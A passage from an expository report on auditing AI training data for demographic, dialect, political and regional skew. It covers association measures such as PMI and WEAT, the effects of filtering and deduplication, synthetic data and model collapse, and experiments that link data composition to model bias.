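The tools' published error rates don't explain the gap either. On standard test sets, FairFace's reported accuracy on gender is 94% and DeepFace's is 97.4%. If each tool misclassified men and women at the same rate, correcting for these errors would change the estimated male shares from 59% and 70% to about 60% and 71%. At least one of the tools must therefore be less accurate on LAION's images than on its test set, or misclassify one sex at a higher rate than the other. It seems safe to say that most of the faces are male, but it is unclear whether the majority is slight or large.

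Both tools labelled 50–60% of the faces as White. The researchers compare this with a "balanced" share of 16%, which is what each group would have if six groups were equal in size. Comparing it with the world's population, which isn't divided equally, would give different gaps, particularly for Asian people. Some smaller groups were overrepresented according to one tool and underrepresented according to the other. For example, DeepFace labelled fewer faces as Black women than one would expect from the numbers of Black people and of women, while FairFace labelled slightly more.

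Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled an entire earlier collection instead of a sample. They downloaded about 376 million captioned images in 2022, more than 90% of the original, and used software to draw a box around each person. Discarding boxes too small to judge left 199.9 million. Three vision-language models labelled a subset of these, and the researchers trained classifiers, mostly on the boxes where all three models agreed, to label the rest.

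About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, and the rest were mixed or unclear. White people made up about 28%, four times the share of the next largest group, but the classifier could not assign a race in more than half of the boxes.

The race classifier was 87.4% accurate on its own test images, but these were probably easier than average because the three models had agreed on them. A better test used 648 images that two people labelled. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.64 between the classifier and the people, and 0.65 between the two people. The classifier is therefore about as good at this task as people, who are not very good at it. The results describe how people in photographs look to others, which may differ from how they would describe themselves.

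### Measuring which words occur together

A collection can mention men and women equally often and still link them with different jobs. The usual way to check is to compare how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

ratio = P(a and b) / [P(a) × P(b)].

In a million sentences, suppose "doctor" occurs in 2,000, "she" in 100,000 and "he" in 200,000. If the words were unrelated, "doctor" would share 200 sentences with "she" and 400 with "he". The actual numbers are 120 and 600, so the ratios are 0.6 and 1.5. (The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI.)

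In the raw counts, "doctor" appears with "he" five times as often as with "she". This overstates the difference in association, because "he" is twice as common as "she" overall. Adjusting for that reduces the factor to 2.5. An assessor should report both figures, because the greater frequency of "he" is also a skew.

A pronoun and the word "doctor" can appear in the same sentence without referring to the same person. "She thanked the doctor" counts as a link between women and medicine, though "she" is not the doctor. Ratios based on small counts are also unreliable. Three occurrences when two are expected give the same ratio of 1.5 as 600 when 400 are expected, but the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

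Girrbach and colleagues used a similar ratio to compare the people in images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words with the people in the whole collection. Men appeared with these words 1.57 times as often as expected, Black people 1.51 times, Middle Eastern people 3.06 times and White people 0.78 times. Some of this may come from accurately captioned news photographs of wars, but a model could still learn the association.

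Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". These words were 73.2% positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% positive near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles. The overall gap therefore depends on the mix of sources, and a developer could change it by adjusting that mix.

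Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used Ducher's Z, a measure from −1 to 1 that divides the difference between the actual and expected overlap by the largest difference possible in that direction. For the invented sentences, Z would be 0.125 for "doctor" and "he", and −0.4 for "doctor" and "she". In LAION-5B, it was 0.42 for male faces and anger, with a margin of about 0.02, and 0.19 for female faces and happiness.

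The small margin again covers only sampling error, not errors by the classifier that judged the emotions, which was right just 66% of the time on its test set. If its training images showed mostly angry men and happy women, it may label a man's face angry more readily than a woman's with the same expression, and the measured stereotype could come partly from the classifier. The researchers used two gender classifiers, but this doesn't address the problem, because the emotion labels were the same for both.

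### Measuring associations in embeddings

Counting also misses associations between words that seldom share a sentence but occur in similar ones. Word embeddings can capture these associations, and NIST lists embeddings among the places to look for latent bias. An assessor can train embeddings on the collection and compare words by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two words' vectors point in the same direction and 0 when the words are unrelated.

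Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the best-known measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in 2017. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For example, X could be "engineer" and "pilot", Y "nurse" and "librarian", A a set of male words and B a set of female ones. Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it is to A than to B:

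s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

The effect size is the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / [standard deviation of s over X and Y together].

If "engineer" scores 0.06, "pilot" 0.04, "nurse" −0.03 and "librarian" −0.05, the averages are 0.05 and −0.04, the standard deviation is 0.046, and d is 1.95 out of a maximum of 2. To test whether chance could explain the result, the assessor shuffles the target words between X and Y many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large.

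Dividing by the standard deviation makes d a measure of how cleanly the two sets separate, regardless of how large the difference between them is. If all four scores were a hundred times smaller, the words would be almost neutral, but d would still be 1.95. An assessor should therefore publish the undivided difference as well.

Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst showed in 2019 that the choice of attribute words can also determine whether WEAT finds bias, and argued that the test tends to overestimate it. Versions of the test for images have a similar weakness. When Girrbach and colleagues compared such scores for an image model with counts from its training data, the correlation ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which photographs represented men and women.

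WEAT also suits older embeddings better than current language models, which represent a word differently in each sentence. A high score may not predict how a model behaves. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between such scores and bias in the tasks they tested. The test is probably best for comparing two versions of a collection, using the same test words and training settings for both, because some of these problems then cancel out.

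### People who write little of the web

NIST's checklist includes the question of how far the digital divide makes training data less representative. To answer it, an assessor needs to compare the data with a source outside the web, such as a census or a survey of languages, because people who are offline are missing from both the data and the web.

Several small disadvantages can multiply into a large one. Suppose two countries have the same number of English speakers, but 90% are online in one and 45% in the other. Each user in the better-connected country publishes four times as many pages, and a crawler finds half of those pages but only a quarter of the other country's. The collection will then have 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 times as many pages from the better-connected country. Improving the crawler would remove only a factor of two.

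The differences between languages can be far larger. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, the multilingual version of C4, contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers. Text in languages with so little data also tends to be of lower quality.

Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to measure regional coverage in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 by assigning each page a region from its web address, for instance from a national ending like ".ng" or from earlier evidence about the same site. This worked for only 25.6% of pages. Even the labels they were most confident in matched the server's location 22% of the time and the region the page declared 41% of the time. These measures capture different things, so a mismatch isn't always an error, but an assessor could get quite different regional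 breakdowns of the same collection depending on which measure they used.

They then sorted pages into 14 cultural categories and 19 world regions. In an earlier version of the analysis, no category had adequate coverage of the Caribbean, mainly because the data included only about one in fifty of the English pages. In the full collection, all 266 combinations of category and region passed the coverage threshold.

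The threshold was only 50 documents out of 30.9 billion, though, and figures for large regions can hide small communities. The collection had 1.33 billion documents in British English and 546 in Chichewa from Malawi. Among the combinations of language and country that the researchers could analyse, 34% took more than half of their documents from a single website. A few depended entirely on one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translation, so text in a language is not always written by its speakers.

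Age, class and disability are harder to measure than region because they can't be inferred from an address. Assessors often search for mentions of groups instead. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) did this with 102,727 web documents by detecting people's names and looking up their gender and country of birth in Wikidata, a public database. This works for politicians and footballers, but most people have no Wikidata entry. Searching for mentions also finds writing about a group, not necessarily by its members, so a collection could mention elderly people constantly and include almost nothing they wrote.

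### Language models as annotators

Assessors increasingly use language models for the tagging, since a model can label more documents in a day than a team of people could in years. The model's own biases then affect the counts. The dialect penalty that Törnberg found in toxicity ratings suggests how large this effect could be.

Suppose 10% of the documents in standard English and 10% of those in African American English are toxic, and a model catches 90% of the toxic documents in each dialect. Its specificity is 97% for standard English but 88% for African American English, so it flags 11.7% of the standard English documents and 19.8% of the African American English ones. An assessor using these counts would report that toxic documents are 1.7 times as common in African American English, although the true rates are equal. Correcting each count with error rates measured separately for that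 dialect gives 10% for both. Using a single error rate for the whole collection would not remove the false gap.

Ceron and colleagues faced this problem with politics. They used two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and let Gemma settle disagreements. Left-leaning documents were more common in every training set:

| Training set | Used for | Left | Right | Left/right ratio |
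|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Post-training on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Post-training on preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The researchers tested the models on news articles that people had labelled. The models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which they often mistook for neutral. This may be because models that lean left treat left-leaning views as ordinary. These results suggest that the true ratios are even higher than those in the table.

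False alarms, where the models label a neutral document as left or right, are a more serious worry. The models did this to 14% of the neutral news articles, but they labelled only 6% of all documents in Dolma 3 as left or right, so their false alarm rate must be lower on ordinary web pages. The published test on web documents doesn't show how much lower, because it covers only left- and right-leaning ones. If the rate were 3%, nearly half of the documents labelled left or right in Dolma 3 would be neutral. If the false alarms fell mostly on one side, they could create or hide much of the imbalance.

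Ceron and colleagues also checked for skew without the models, by counting articles from news outlets with known leanings. Left-leaning outlets were again more common in the three pretraining collections where this count was possible. The direction of the skew is therefore fairly well established, but its size is not. Whether the skew is a fault depends on what the collections are compared with, and the researchers don't argue that the two sides should be equal.

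Agreement between several models is weaker evidence than agreement between people with different backgrounds, because models trained on similar web text can share the same mistakes. Keeping only the items on which all the models agree, as Girrbach and colleagues mostly did to train their classifiers, also removes many of the ambiguous cases. A better check is to have people label a few hundred documents from each group the assessor wants to compare, without seeing the model's answers.

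Sometimes people can't supply a reliable answer either. Al Ghussin and colleagues had two people assign 100 topics to the 14 cultural categories, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.25). Even after discussion, they could not agree on a category for 15 topics. The language model matched their choice on 22.4% of the other 85. The researchers therefore treat their results on culture as exploratory. The correction for classifier error would not help much here, because calculating the error rates requires a set of correct answers.

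## What filtering, duplicates and synthetic data do to the mix

The text a developer collects can be very different from the text a model trains on. C4 began as a web crawl with about 1.4 trillion tokens of apparently English text. Its makers dropped lines that didn't end in punctuation and documents with fewer than five sentences, among other things, which left 198 billion tokens. Filtering with a list of banned words then cut this to 156 billion, or 11% of the original. OpenAI cut the web crawls for GPT-3 even more, from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

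An assessor needs to know each group's share of the data before and after every processing step. If she examines only the finished dataset, she may find a skew but can't tell which step caused it, and she can miss the skew entirely if she examines only the raw collection.

### Retention rates

The basic measure is the retention rate:

retention rate = (group's text after the step) / (group's text before the step).

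Suppose 5% of a million collected documents are in one dialect, and a filter keeps 42% of those documents and 60% of the rest. The developer then applies a second filter that keeps the same percentages of each group.

| | Dialect | Other text | Dialect's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 50,000 | 950,000 | 5.0% |
| After one filter | 21,000 | 570,000 | 3.6% |
| After two filters | 8,820 | 342,000 | 2.5% |

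Each filter multiplies the ratio of dialect to other text by 0.42/0.60 = 0.7. Five such filters would reduce the dialect's share to 0.9%, even though none looks drastic alone.

Real filters overlap, which makes their combined effect harder to predict. If two filters penalise the same slang, the first will already have removed most of what the second would catch. This means rates measured for each filter separately can't just be multiplied, and most published audits test filters separately. The developer can measure the effect of the actual sequence, but outsiders usually see only the final dataset.

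A filter's measured effect also depends on whether the assessor counts documents or tokens. C4's list of banned words removed 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a banned word. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for those that stayed.

### Language identification

Developers who want English text usually begin with a language detector. C4's makers kept a page only if the detector was at least 99% confident that it was English.

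In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten language and quality filters on pages from 10.3 million websites that each had an "about" page. Software extracted the creator's country, interests and occupation from that page. The language detector CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe.

Some of this difference came from subject matter. About 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a group of product and equipment pages that the detectors gave low scores. But Asian pages still got the lowest language scores after the researchers controlled for topic. The detectors sometimes mistook names of people, places and products for another language. Other pages were in fact bilingual, such as those with a Chinese translation next to the English. A developer could keep the English part of such a page by running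 the detector on each paragraph.

The test probably understates the loss, because Lucy and colleagues started with pages that another detector had already rated as more likely English than not. They found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP, so wealth alone does not seem to explain why some countries score higher.

### Blocklists

C4's filter removed any document that contained even one word from a list of banned words, such as "sex". The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by their wording. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

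The list removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as white-aligned English. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", Dodge and colleagues judged 22% of the "lesbian" ones and 36% of the "gay" ones to be neither offensive nor sexual.

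The dialect figures are less reliable than they look. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three speakers of African American English check some of the C4 texts picked out by the same classifier, which was trained on tweets. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the classifier rated 50–60% likely to contain it, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The blocklist clearly removed more of the text that the classifier picks out, but we can't treat 42% as the share of Black Americans' writing that C4 lost.

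### Toxicity and quality classifiers

Many newer filters score a whole document. To build a quality classifier, a developer typically chooses reference text that seems good, such as Wikipedia, and trains the classifier to distinguish it from random web pages. The resulting quality score measures how similar a document is to the reference text.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, using Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as the reference text. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and found that articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

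Each of these effects was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. All the school and area characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered much more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than ones about food.

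The scores were also only weakly related to other measures of quality. The filter scored reliable and unreliable news outlets about the same, and gave low scores to Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays. A developer who wants accurate text would need a different filter.

Lucy and colleagues also found that a page's topic strongly influenced whether filters kept it. When they removed the tenth of pages that scored lowest on a filter similar to GPT-3's, they lost a third of the pages by home inspectors. Nearly all of their filters kept more pages by individuals than by organisations, even within the same topic. The researchers had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay for editors.

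More recent filters have similar problems. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text. The dialect's estimated share fell about thirtyfold, from 0.03% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a version its developers filtered to select text that resembles teaching material. This loss may be acceptable for a model that answers science questions but serious for a public chatbot.

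*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) also found that quality filtering left most of the toxic content in place. The paper compared how many mentions of named entities, such as people, several kinds of filter removed. One word list removed 1–4.2% of these mentions, while filters that compare documents with a reference removed 11.2–44.6%.

A 2026 audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters on sentences from a web crawl. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's word list flagged 61% of those that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. The figures were 77% for transgender people and 49% for cisgender people. Because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged, these percentages don't measure how often the list would remove an ordinary sentence about a woman. Which group is flagged more often also depends on the filter, since a list of racist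 and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

### Removing hate without removing people

Removing hateful text leaves a model with less abuse to imitate, which most benefits members of the groups that the abuse targets. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* cites a 2024 experiment by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in which toxicity filtering made models less likely to produce unsafe text but also lowered their benchmark scores. C4's list also partly worked as intended. Deas and colleagues found that texts in African American English were less often inappropriate or stereotyped after the list had been applied. Annotators rated about a quarter of the remaining texts as still reinforcing stereotypes, but they hardly agreed with one another on that question.

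Abuse of a group is hard to filter out because it often contains the same words as writing by or about the group. A gay man's account of being insulted may repeat the insult. Filters can also flag medical advice. In the 2026 audit, one toxicity classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts.

In the audit, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This is probably higher than the usual rate of false alarms, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two students also can't represent everyone whom such text might hurt. Among 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged, a separate safety model still labelled 2,948 as toxic or as harmful portrayals of people.

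To compare filters fairly, a developer needs at least two figures for each group, the shares of hateful and harmless text about the group that each filter removes. Suppose one filter removes 90% of the hateful text about gay people and 20% of the harmless text, while another removes 85% and 4%. Most developers should probably choose the second, unless the hateful text it leaves in is unusually dangerous. Developers can complete NIST's checklist item on hate speech filtering without reporting either figure.

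### Duplicates

If a dataset contains ten copies of a page, the page has ten times the influence on the training error. Suppose 1% of the distinct documents in a collection come from a news agency, and each appears ten times because other sites reprinted it. If every other document appears once, the agency supplies 10/(10 + 99), or 9.2%, of the documents in the training data.

Large collections contain a lot of repetition. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in LAION-2B-en were duplicates. In 2021, Katherine Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in C4. Models they trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often.

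Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can compute a short code for each document and look for matches. For near-copies, it can split each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, and compare the sets of runs A and B:

similarity = (runs in both A and B) / (runs in either A or B).

If two news reports have 100 distinct runs each and share 90, their similarity is 90/110, or 0.82. A developer who removes one document from any pair above 0.8 would drop one of the reports.

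Retention rates after deduplication can also differ between groups. A language whose online text is largely reprinted religious works or official notices would lose more of its text than a language with millions of separate authors. Its share of the mix would fall, though its speakers might be no worse off, since the copies added nothing new.

Removing more duplicates doesn't always improve training data. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, reported in 2024 that removing duplicates across all their crawls eliminated more than 90% of one crawl from 2013. A model trained on what remained did worse than one trained on the text they had removed. This may be because useful pages stay online for years and turn up in many crawls, while junk often appears once.

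### Mixing weights

Developers don't usually draw on their sources in proportion to size. They choose a weight for each source, and a group's share of the final mix is

Σ (weight of source) × (group's share of that source).

OpenAI drew 60% of GPT-3's training mix from filtered web crawls, although the crawls made up about 82% of the available tokens. Another 22% came from pages popular on Reddit, 8% from each of two book collections and 3% from Wikipedia. (The total is 101% because of rounding.) OpenAI trained the model on Wikipedia's text about three times on average, but on less than half of the crawl text.

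If a dialect made up 1% of the crawls and never appeared elsewhere, it would be 0.8% of the collected tokens but only 0.6% of the mix. An assessor who had all the documents but not the weights would overestimate the dialect's share of the mix. The weights can also change during training. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, finished pretraining its OLMo 2 models on a separate, smaller mix, so one set of shares cannot describe their training data.

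### How much of the data is synthetic

Developers add some synthetic data to the mix themselves, and they should know how much. NIST suggests considering it as a way to protect privacy, provided it doesn't make the data too uniform. Other synthetic text arrives unlabelled in web crawls, and an assessor can only estimate its share.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, and estimates that about 24% of pages in the last crawl contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. A developer who favours university pages will therefore get less synthetic text than one who uses the whole crawl. The share of words is probably lower than the share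 of pages, because a page counts even if AI wrote only part of it.

The detectors make many mistakes. The researchers set their main detector to wrongly flag 1% of human writing in a test set. But on web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online, it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The researchers used these old pages to correct the later counts, using a more elaborate version of the sensitivity and specificity formula that assessors use for other classifiers.

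Missed text is harder to correct for. In one benchmark, the detector caught 72% of fully AI-written English texts but only 36% of non-English ones. For example, it might flag 10% of the pages in some language, including 5% of the human-written ones. If it catches 36% of AI-written pages, their true share is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.36 − 0.05), or 16%. If it catches 70%, their true share is under 8%.

That is a realistic range of uncertainty. The non-English test texts came from models of around 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test sets covered. The researchers' 95% interval of 15.4–18.4% for pages without English therefore seems too narrow. Their English estimate is more reliable.

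A commercial detector from the same company flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages and caught 71% of the non-English AI texts. Visokay and colleagues used it only as a check, because of its cost and because it tended to miss the same texts as their main detector. Even a perfect count of AI texts would not measure every risk, because synthetic data can pass on traits that are not visible in its text.

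### Model collapse

The main worry about synthetic data is model collapse, the loss of variety that NIST warns about. The simplest version works like this:

1. A developer trains a model on human text, 1% of which is in a certain dialect.
2. The model learns the right proportion and writes 100 documents. The chance that none of them is in the dialect is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.
3. The developer trains the next model on those 100 documents alone. If the dialect is missing, this model can't learn it, and neither can any later one.
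4. If the dialect survives, it faces the same risk in the next generation, with a share that may have moved up or down by chance.

Generating more documents protects the dialect but not rarer material. If the model writes a million documents, a fact that should appear in one document per million also has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them. Models may also systematically under-produce rare material, which would speed up the loss.

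In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small language model on its own output. By the ninth generation, it answered a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a similar result for data that follow a bell curve. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the distance from the original data is expected to approach its maximum, and larger batches only delay this.

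These results assume that developers throw the old data away. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple regression model, the error after k generations is k times the original error if new data replace old, but never more than about 1.64 times if the data accumulate. They found the same pattern in small language and image models. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) cites several other studies that agree.

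Real data change the result because they keep reintroducing whatever the models have lost. Suppose a dialect is 5% of human text, and each model uses it only 80% as often as it appeared in the training data. If a fraction r of every training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the previous model, the dialect's share of the training data settles at

r × 5% / [1 − 0.8(1 − r)].

| Human share of each training set | Dialect's eventual share |
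|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 76% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 5.0% |

Even 1% human text keeps the dialect from vanishing, and *The Deterministic Horizon* also finds that 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. But at 0.24%, the dialect has only a twentieth of its true share, so a developer could avoid collapse and still have a severe skew.

Researchers also disagree about how much synthetic data is safe, partly because they define collapse differently. Some mean performance that degrades without limit, while *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) counts any fall in performance on unseen examples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. This warning is easier to reconcile with the other results if "collapse" includes modest losses.

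Selecting the data carefully seems to help. In one experiment in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), researchers pooled 32,768 original photographs, 10,000 generated images and 10,000 new photographs. A model trained on images chosen from the pool for variety did much better than one trained on a random sample, and it also beat a model trained only on the original photographs. Developers can also have synthetic answers checked before using them, so commercial practice may be safer than the experiments with unfiltered output suggest.

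*Context Collapse* (2026) adds that people are unlikely to adopt a new model that performs worse than the old one. This makes a complete collapse improbable, but it protects small groups less, because a model can get much worse at a rare dialect and still score well overall.

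## Testing whether skew in the data changes what the model does

A developer may know that a filter halved a dialect's share of the training data without knowing whether this made her model worse at handling the dialect. Researchers have three kinds of evidence on such questions. The strongest comes from data interventions, in which they change the data, retrain the model and compare its behaviour. Training data attribution is the next strongest, and estimates, without retraining the model, how much particular examples contributed to an output. Correlations between the data's contents and the model's behaviour are the weakest, because something else may explain both.

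Correlations are also by far the easiest to obtain, while intervention studies tend to be small. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that researchers lack studies that quantitatively link imbalances in the data to bias in a language model through every stage of training.

### Correlations between data and behaviour

Factual questions are a good place to start because the answers are easy to mark. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. This suggests that models will answer less accurately about people and places the web seldom describes. But facts that appear in many documents may also be easier to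 guess, which would explain some of the difference.

Political slant is harder to measure. Ceron and colleagues, who found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training set they sampled, also compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the environment. They scored the data on each issue as

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing),

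so 60 documents in favour and 20 against would give 0.5. To score the models, they used 239 statements from European websites that match voters with parties, and collected 2,160 answers to each one in different wordings. The average correlation between data and model was 0.88. It was 0.92 for OLMo 3's base model and its main pretraining set. For Pythia, an older open model that gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.93.

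This is weaker evidence than a figure of 0.88 suggests. Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per issue. The four pretraining sets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's opinions would presumably match another model's training data about as well as its own. The result fits the idea that models pick up political views from text, but it can't show that different text would have produced a different model. Ceron and colleagues also describe the link as an association, not a proven cause.

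Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, made a correlation more informative by following it through training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. For each pair, they measured how much more strongly the words in the stereotyped sentence were associated in the pretraining text than those in the other sentence, and how much the model preferred the stereotyped sentence. The two measures were unrelated in untrained models but positively correlated from 2,000 training steps onwards in both model families tested, even after the researchers controlled for sentence length and word frequency.

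In the smallest OLMo 2 model, stereotyped preferences rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills. A developer who wants to prevent these preferences by changing the data would therefore probably have to change it from the start of pretraining.

### Face recognition algorithms from different countries

NIST's best-known evidence on this question comes from face recognition. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. These algorithms give a pair of photographs a similarity score and report a match if the score reaches a threshold, which is usually the same for everyone. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people.

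False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. On good-quality photographs from applications for immigration benefits, they were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. For example, when one algorithm compared different people of the same sex and country of birth, it wrongly matched about 5 in every 100,000 pairs of people born in Poland and about 240 in every 100,000 born in Vietnam.

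However, several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. All the algorithms processed the same photographs, so neither the photographs nor a universal difficulty with East Asian faces can explain the reversal. The most obvious explanation is that Chinese developers trained on more East Asian faces.

NIST didn't see the training images, though. Grother and colleagues used the developer's location as a proxy for them, trained no algorithms, and stated that they had not tried to explain the causes of their results. Chinese developers may also have tested their algorithms more on East Asian faces and fixed the errors they found. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the current page for these tests, lists under-representation in the training images as a possible cause of false positive gaps. To settle the question, a developer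 would have to train the same algorithm several times with different shares of each group in the training images.

Training data are less likely to explain some of the other gaps. False negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, usually differed in rate between groups by less than a factor of three and depended heavily on image quality. Poor lighting of dark-skinned people can raise their false negative rate even if the training data are balanced.

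### Retraining on changed data

Kandpal and colleagues followed up their correlation with an experiment. They removed every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any question in a chosen set, then trained a new model from scratch. Accuracy on those questions fell, so the documents had accounted for at least some of it. However, the researchers had to delete about 30% of the training data, which changes a lot else about a model.

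Training a large model twice is usually too expensive, so researchers tend to change only one stretch of the training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with OLMo 2 models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose developers had published the training data in order and saved copies of the model along the way. Their test of gender bias worked like this:

1. Give the model sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun, and ask which person the pronoun refers to. Select the sentences that the model gets right when the pronoun fits the stereotype and wrong when it doesn't.
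2. Find the documents in the next stretch of training data that mention those professions.
3. Change the pronouns in these documents from the stereotyped gender to the other one.
4. Start from the same saved copy and train on the original text and on the altered text, three times each.

The altered text reduced the bias in both models, for jobs associated with men and jobs associated with women. This is strong evidence that the pronouns in the data affect the bias, because the researchers changed nothing else. But they retrained the smaller model for only 500 steps and the larger one for only 150, early in pretraining, so we don't know how long the effect would have lasted.

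The same researchers found facts surprisingly hard to remove. They replaced the documents that mentioned, say, both France and Paris just before the model learned that Paris is the capital. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either one, 17% to 44% of the text.

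In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without particular kinds of sentence. Removing sentences with the grammatical pattern that allows "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore" cut accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, where guessing would score 50%. Removing sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact cut accuracy on facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. If stereotypes behave more like facts than like grammar, deleting the documents that state them will leave much of the bias in place.

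Retraining also produces differences by chance. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated the same training run, which they attribute to how the work was split between processors. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a small model that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. On one benchmark, the overall bias score varied by 4 points between copies, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. If a developer changed her data once, retrained once and saw that score drop by ten points, she would have little evidence that the new data caused the drop.

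This makes some results on data mixes hard to interpret. Yahia and colleagues also examined 25 models trained on different mixes. Keeping only the top 10% of documents as ranked by a quality filter raised the bias score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on two benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions. They conclude that a filter's effect depends on the collection and the type of bias. That may well be true, but they had only one model per mix, and the changes from filtering are no larger than the variation between the ten identical copies of the smaller model.

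### Interventions on political text

In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues gave small language models extra training on partisan text and found that the models' political leanings shifted. The shift carried over to classifiers built on the models to detect hate speech and misinformation.

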